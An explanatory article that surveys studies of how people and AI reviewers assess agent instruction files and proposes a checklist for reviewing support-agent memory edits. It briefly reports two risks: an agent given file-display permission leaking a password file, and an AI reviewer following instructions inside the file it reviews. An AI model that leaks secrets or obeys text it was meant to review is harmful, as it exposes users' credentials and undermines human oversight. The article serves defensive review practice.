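| Audience | Advice meant for a person, not the agent | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Triviality | A line that changes nothing | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Overreach | Whether the rule should exist at all | 3.9% | 0.2% |

A reviewer can settle some of these by looking only at the project's files. One AI reviewer corrected "multpile", another found a link with incorrect capitalization, and a third noticed that a required software version differed from the one in the project's settings. For a support agent, the equivalents would be a misspelled greeting, a dead link to a form, and a refund period that differs from the policy file.

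Other comments required knowledge of how the project worked. A reviewer at Open Food Facts, a food database, corrected a description of what a command did. At Decidim, software for public consultations, a reviewer pointed out that the project had adopted another tool, so a problem described in the file should no longer occur. The file for PrivateBin, a tool for sharing text, mentioned a folder that the project had never had. The reviewer guessed that the mention came from the project's advice on secure installation, in which case the information was true but in the wrong context. Consolidation can cause the same kind of error if it turns a customer's report about another company's app into a lesson about the app of the agent's own company.

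Missing content was by far the most common concern, accounting for about a third of people's substantive comments. In a guide to testing mobile app security, for instance, a reviewer asked for a list of what someone needs before running a test. A reviewer of a Microsoft tool questioned a vague phrase, asking whether "Native component issue" meant anything to the author and requesting an example. A section of another file only repeated the project's guide for contributors.

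Some reviewers thought about what the agent would do with a rule. One wanted the agent to load a rule only when a task called for it. At LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a reviewer objected to having an AI do the work of a linter, a program that checks code style. At Langfuse, which makes monitoring tools, someone warned that permission to display any file would let Claude read a file of passwords and send its contents to the model.

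The last four categories concern whether the text belongs in the instruction file. Reviewers wanted general advice moved to the contributor guide, objected that a passage was "not for Claude", and dismissed a section that only listed the software a project depends on. A reviewer at Quarkus, a Java framework, asked, "are we certain we want AIs to be using onlyIf?" That question would be reasonable even if the rule were accurate and well written.

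A reviewer of Lesson 11 in the invented memory edit needs to ask whether the rule should exist. Human reviewers questioned this about a rule in only about one comment in 26, and AI reviewers did so in one comment in 500.

People reviewing instruction files commented mostly on what was missing, false or unnecessary, and a low share of their comments were about spelling and layout. This is encouraging, because records of code review suggested that a person reviewing lessons might comment mostly on phrasing. The high share of comments about missing content doesn't mean that reviewers found most of what was missing.

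### AI reviewers and human concerns

People and AI reviewers comment on different things. The researchers looked at 139 pull requests in which both had reviewed an instruction file written by AI. In 109 of them (78%), the AI missed at least one substantive point that a person raised. The paper does not count the valid points that the AI raised and the people missed, so we can't tell which found more.

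The AI reviewers in these projects may also have been set up mainly to check code, so Yang and colleagues ran three AI reviewers themselves on 446 of the 468 pull requests with sound human comments. These 446 contained 1,912 human concerns. The paper reports 12 missing pull requests, but the difference is 22. The reviewers were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each used its built-in review command and could read the whole project as it stood at the time.

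| Type of human concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Executability | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Staleness | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fabrication | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| Triviality | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overreach | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| All 16 types | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Together, the three AI reviewers raised 6.9% of the concerns that human reviewers raised, and in 78% of the pull requests they raised none of them. Codex did worst, partly because about a third of its reviews were very short and didn't address the instruction file.

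Two human judges counted a person's concern as covered only if the AI review contained a passage that raised the same point and took the same side. Other valid points did not raise the AI's score. For example, if a file had ten defects, a person commented on two of them and the AI correctly reported the other eight, the AI would score 0%.

AI reviewers comment on formatting far more than people do, yet they recovered only 2 of the 76 points that people made about it. They can plainly notice formatting problems, so most of these misses probably come from picking different points out of many possible ones. The table doesn't fully support the paper's view that AI is blind to whether a rule should exist. OpenCode and Claude Code each recovered 5 of the 98 concerns about overreach, a slightly higher rate than their overall scores. It is more troubling that no AI comment matched a human concern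 about fabricated content, but there were only 38 such cases.

The test also lacks a human comparison. In the code inspections at Lucent, two people reading the same code typically found no defects in common. If a second person reviewed these 446 pull requests and the judges applied the same rule, that person too might raise only a small share of the first reviewer's concerns. The paper cites scores of 20% to 32% for single AI tools on a benchmark of code reviews, but the two tests differ too much for the gap in scores to show how much harder instruction files are to review.

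The test can't show what the human reviewers missed either, because the list of concerns contains only what they wrote. It therefore doesn't measure how well people or AI detect problems.

The human comments seem to have been useful. The researchers found only 25 of 1,987 clearly wrong. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers had missed. That share is somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used an author's response as evidence that a comment was sound.

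A company could reasonably have an AI reviewer check a memory edit for broken links and inconsistencies, but an AI review with no objections is poor evidence that the lessons in the edit are sound. In one pull request, the instruction file mentioned a folder that didn't exist, yet OpenCode listed the "correct folder structure" among the file's strengths. A support manager who read such praise first might not check the folder.

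Yang and colleagues also suspect that an AI reviewer can start to follow the file it is reviewing, because its software loads the file as instructions. They give no counts, so this remains a hypothesis, but passing proposed lessons to the reviewing model as quoted text would be an easy way to avoid the problem.

### How instruction files change after review

In most projects, developers change instruction files by adding to them, so later edits may not repair what the first review missed. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) followed 2,303 files and found that between 59% and 67%, depending on the format, had appeared in more than one commit. A typical commit to a CLAUDE.md file added 57 words, while typical deletions were under 15 words in every format. In a sample of 100 later commits that the researchers read by hand, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing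 ones and at most 19 deleted any.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) reports less activity. Developers had never changed half of the 155 AGENTS.md files it covers and had changed another 23% only once. The gap between this result and the earlier one is smaller than it looks, because the earlier count seems to include the commit that created each file. If so, "more than one commit" means at least one later change, which 59% of AGENTS.md files had, compared with 50% in this study. Many of the 155 files were also new, because the format only appeared in 2025.

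In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 448 files with at least one recorded edit. Four in ten had exactly one edit, and in the typical file one person made all the edits. Developers added 4,297 section headings and removed 1,099. If agent memory grows in the same way, most lessons that could conflict with a new one will be old ones that the diff doesn't show.

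In the same study, researchers compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different instruction files in one repository. In 62 pairs (16%), an agent would act differently depending on which section it followed. For example, in Dawarich, a program that records where its user has been, one file has an instruction to check formatting with Prettier and another has an instruction to use Biome. Half of the 386 pairs covered different parts of a project, so some of the 62 differences may be intentional.

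### Rules that were never true

An instruction can be wrong because it has gone out of date or because it was false when written. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, distinguished the two by checking instruction files against the history of the code. They first looked at 44,732 statements that correctly named a file or folder when written. Over a typical period of less than two months, 2.6% went out of date. Developers fixed 61% of those, mostly in the same commit that moved the file. The rest were still wrong when last checked, after a median of two months.

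Although few statements went out of date in that short time, 12 percent of the projects had at least one that did. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes stale lines as common in practice.

Rules about how parts of a program may depend on one another did worse. The researchers confirmed that the code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written. Nearly all of those 33 stayed broken, and in most cases the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file. One file banned a data-handling library that the code used in 107 places. Some of these rules described a change that the team had only begun to make, but few files mentioned this.

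A support company could do the same with a lesson such as "Refunds go through the new billing system" if half of its customers are still on the old one. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the wording doesn't help in such cases because an instruction is phrased as a command, even though it may only record how things were when its author wrote it. The phrasing stays the same after the facts change, so the reviewer sees no sign of doubt, and the agent's software presents the instruction as something to obey.

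These results are a reason to check a lesson before it takes effect, because an error that is there from the start won't prompt a correction later if nothing changes to draw attention to it. They are also a reason to check the lesson again when a policy or system changes, since text that isn't updated at once often stays out of date for a long time.

None of these studies shows whether more careful editing makes agents work better. Voria, Cannavale and colleagues plan to compare types of edits with the quality of the code that agents write afterwards (*How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?*, 2026). As of June 2026, they had published only their plan.

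### From instruction files to agent memory

The share of memory edits that get some attention should be higher than 27.6%. A developer who reviews a pull request may never scroll to the instruction file, whereas a support manager who is asked to approve twelve lessons sees only those lessons. She could still approve them out of habit.

The figure applies fairly well to companies that store lessons in a project's instruction files. An agent that adds a lesson to AGENTS.md in the same pull request as its code creates the conditions in which reviewers most often overlooked the file. Putting the lesson in its own pull request would take little effort. The study doesn't show how much this would help, because pull requests that changed only instruction files may differ from mixed ones in other ways.

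The kinds of concern reviewers raised probably carry over to memory edits better than the rates do, because in both cases an agent acts on ordinary language that no compiler or test checks first. The rates could differ a good deal because people write most instruction files on purpose, while consolidation draws lessons from whatever happened in past conversations. Fabricated content was the subject of 1.5% of the human comments on instruction files, and it may be more common in text that a model wrote without supervision. Lost conditions may also be more common. Most of the pull requests deleted nothing from the instruction files, so their reviewers had few chances to notice a deletion like the one in lesson 7.

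### An untested draft checklist for lessons

The categories can be turned into questions about a single lesson. Asking them about each lesson separately makes sense because, as *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports, even instructions on the same topic differ sharply in whether anyone can verify them. No experiment has tested this draft:

| Question | Concerns it covers | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
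| 1. What confirms this, and is that source up to date? | Factual accuracy, staleness | The policy file or price list |
| 2. Which conversations is it based on, and would it hold for other customers? | Fabrication, factual accuracy | The linked conversations |
| 3. When does it apply, and does the wording make that clear? | Completeness, specificity | The old text, for any deleted condition |
| 4. Does it conflict with a policy or another lesson? | Consistency | The policy file and unchanged lessons on the topic |
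| 5. Does it change what the agent aims for or is allowed to do? | Overreach, security | The agent's stated purpose and permissions |
| 6. If the edit deletes a lesson, what will the agent do in those cases now? | Completeness | The deleted text |
| 7. Would the agent do anything worse without this lesson? | Triviality, conciseness, wrong mechanism | Other lessons and existing software checks |

The draft leaves out spelling, broken links and loading because software can check them or the person who sets up the agent should decide them. Question 2 is useful only if the product links each lesson to the conversations behind it. Question 6 has weaker support from the census than the others because so few of the pull requests in the census deleted instructions, but experiments on consolidation show that deletions can do a lot of damage.

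In the invented edit, question 1 points to the wrong refund period in lesson 4, question 3 to the condition missing from lesson 7, and questions 4 and 5 to lesson 11. These matches are not evidence that the checklist works, because anyone who knows about the three defects will write questions that fit them.

Seven questions per lesson are too many for a six-minute review, so the manager could ask question 5 about every lesson and all seven only about lessons that affect payments, cancellations or personal data. She would then have to recognize those lessons, and she could miss lesson 11, which mentions refunds only in passing, as a way to calm an upset customer.

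Another weakness is that the categories come from comments, so they cover what reviewers already notice. Without any checklist, people asked about missing content more than anything else, so reminding them to look for it may add little. The experiments on guided reading found the largest gains when a prompt named a problem that reviewers usually neglected. If a product has room for only one sentence above the diff, question 5 is a better choice than a general reminder to check that the lessons are complete. A company could test this by planting a few wrong lessons and giving some reviewers the single sentence, some the full list and some no guidance.
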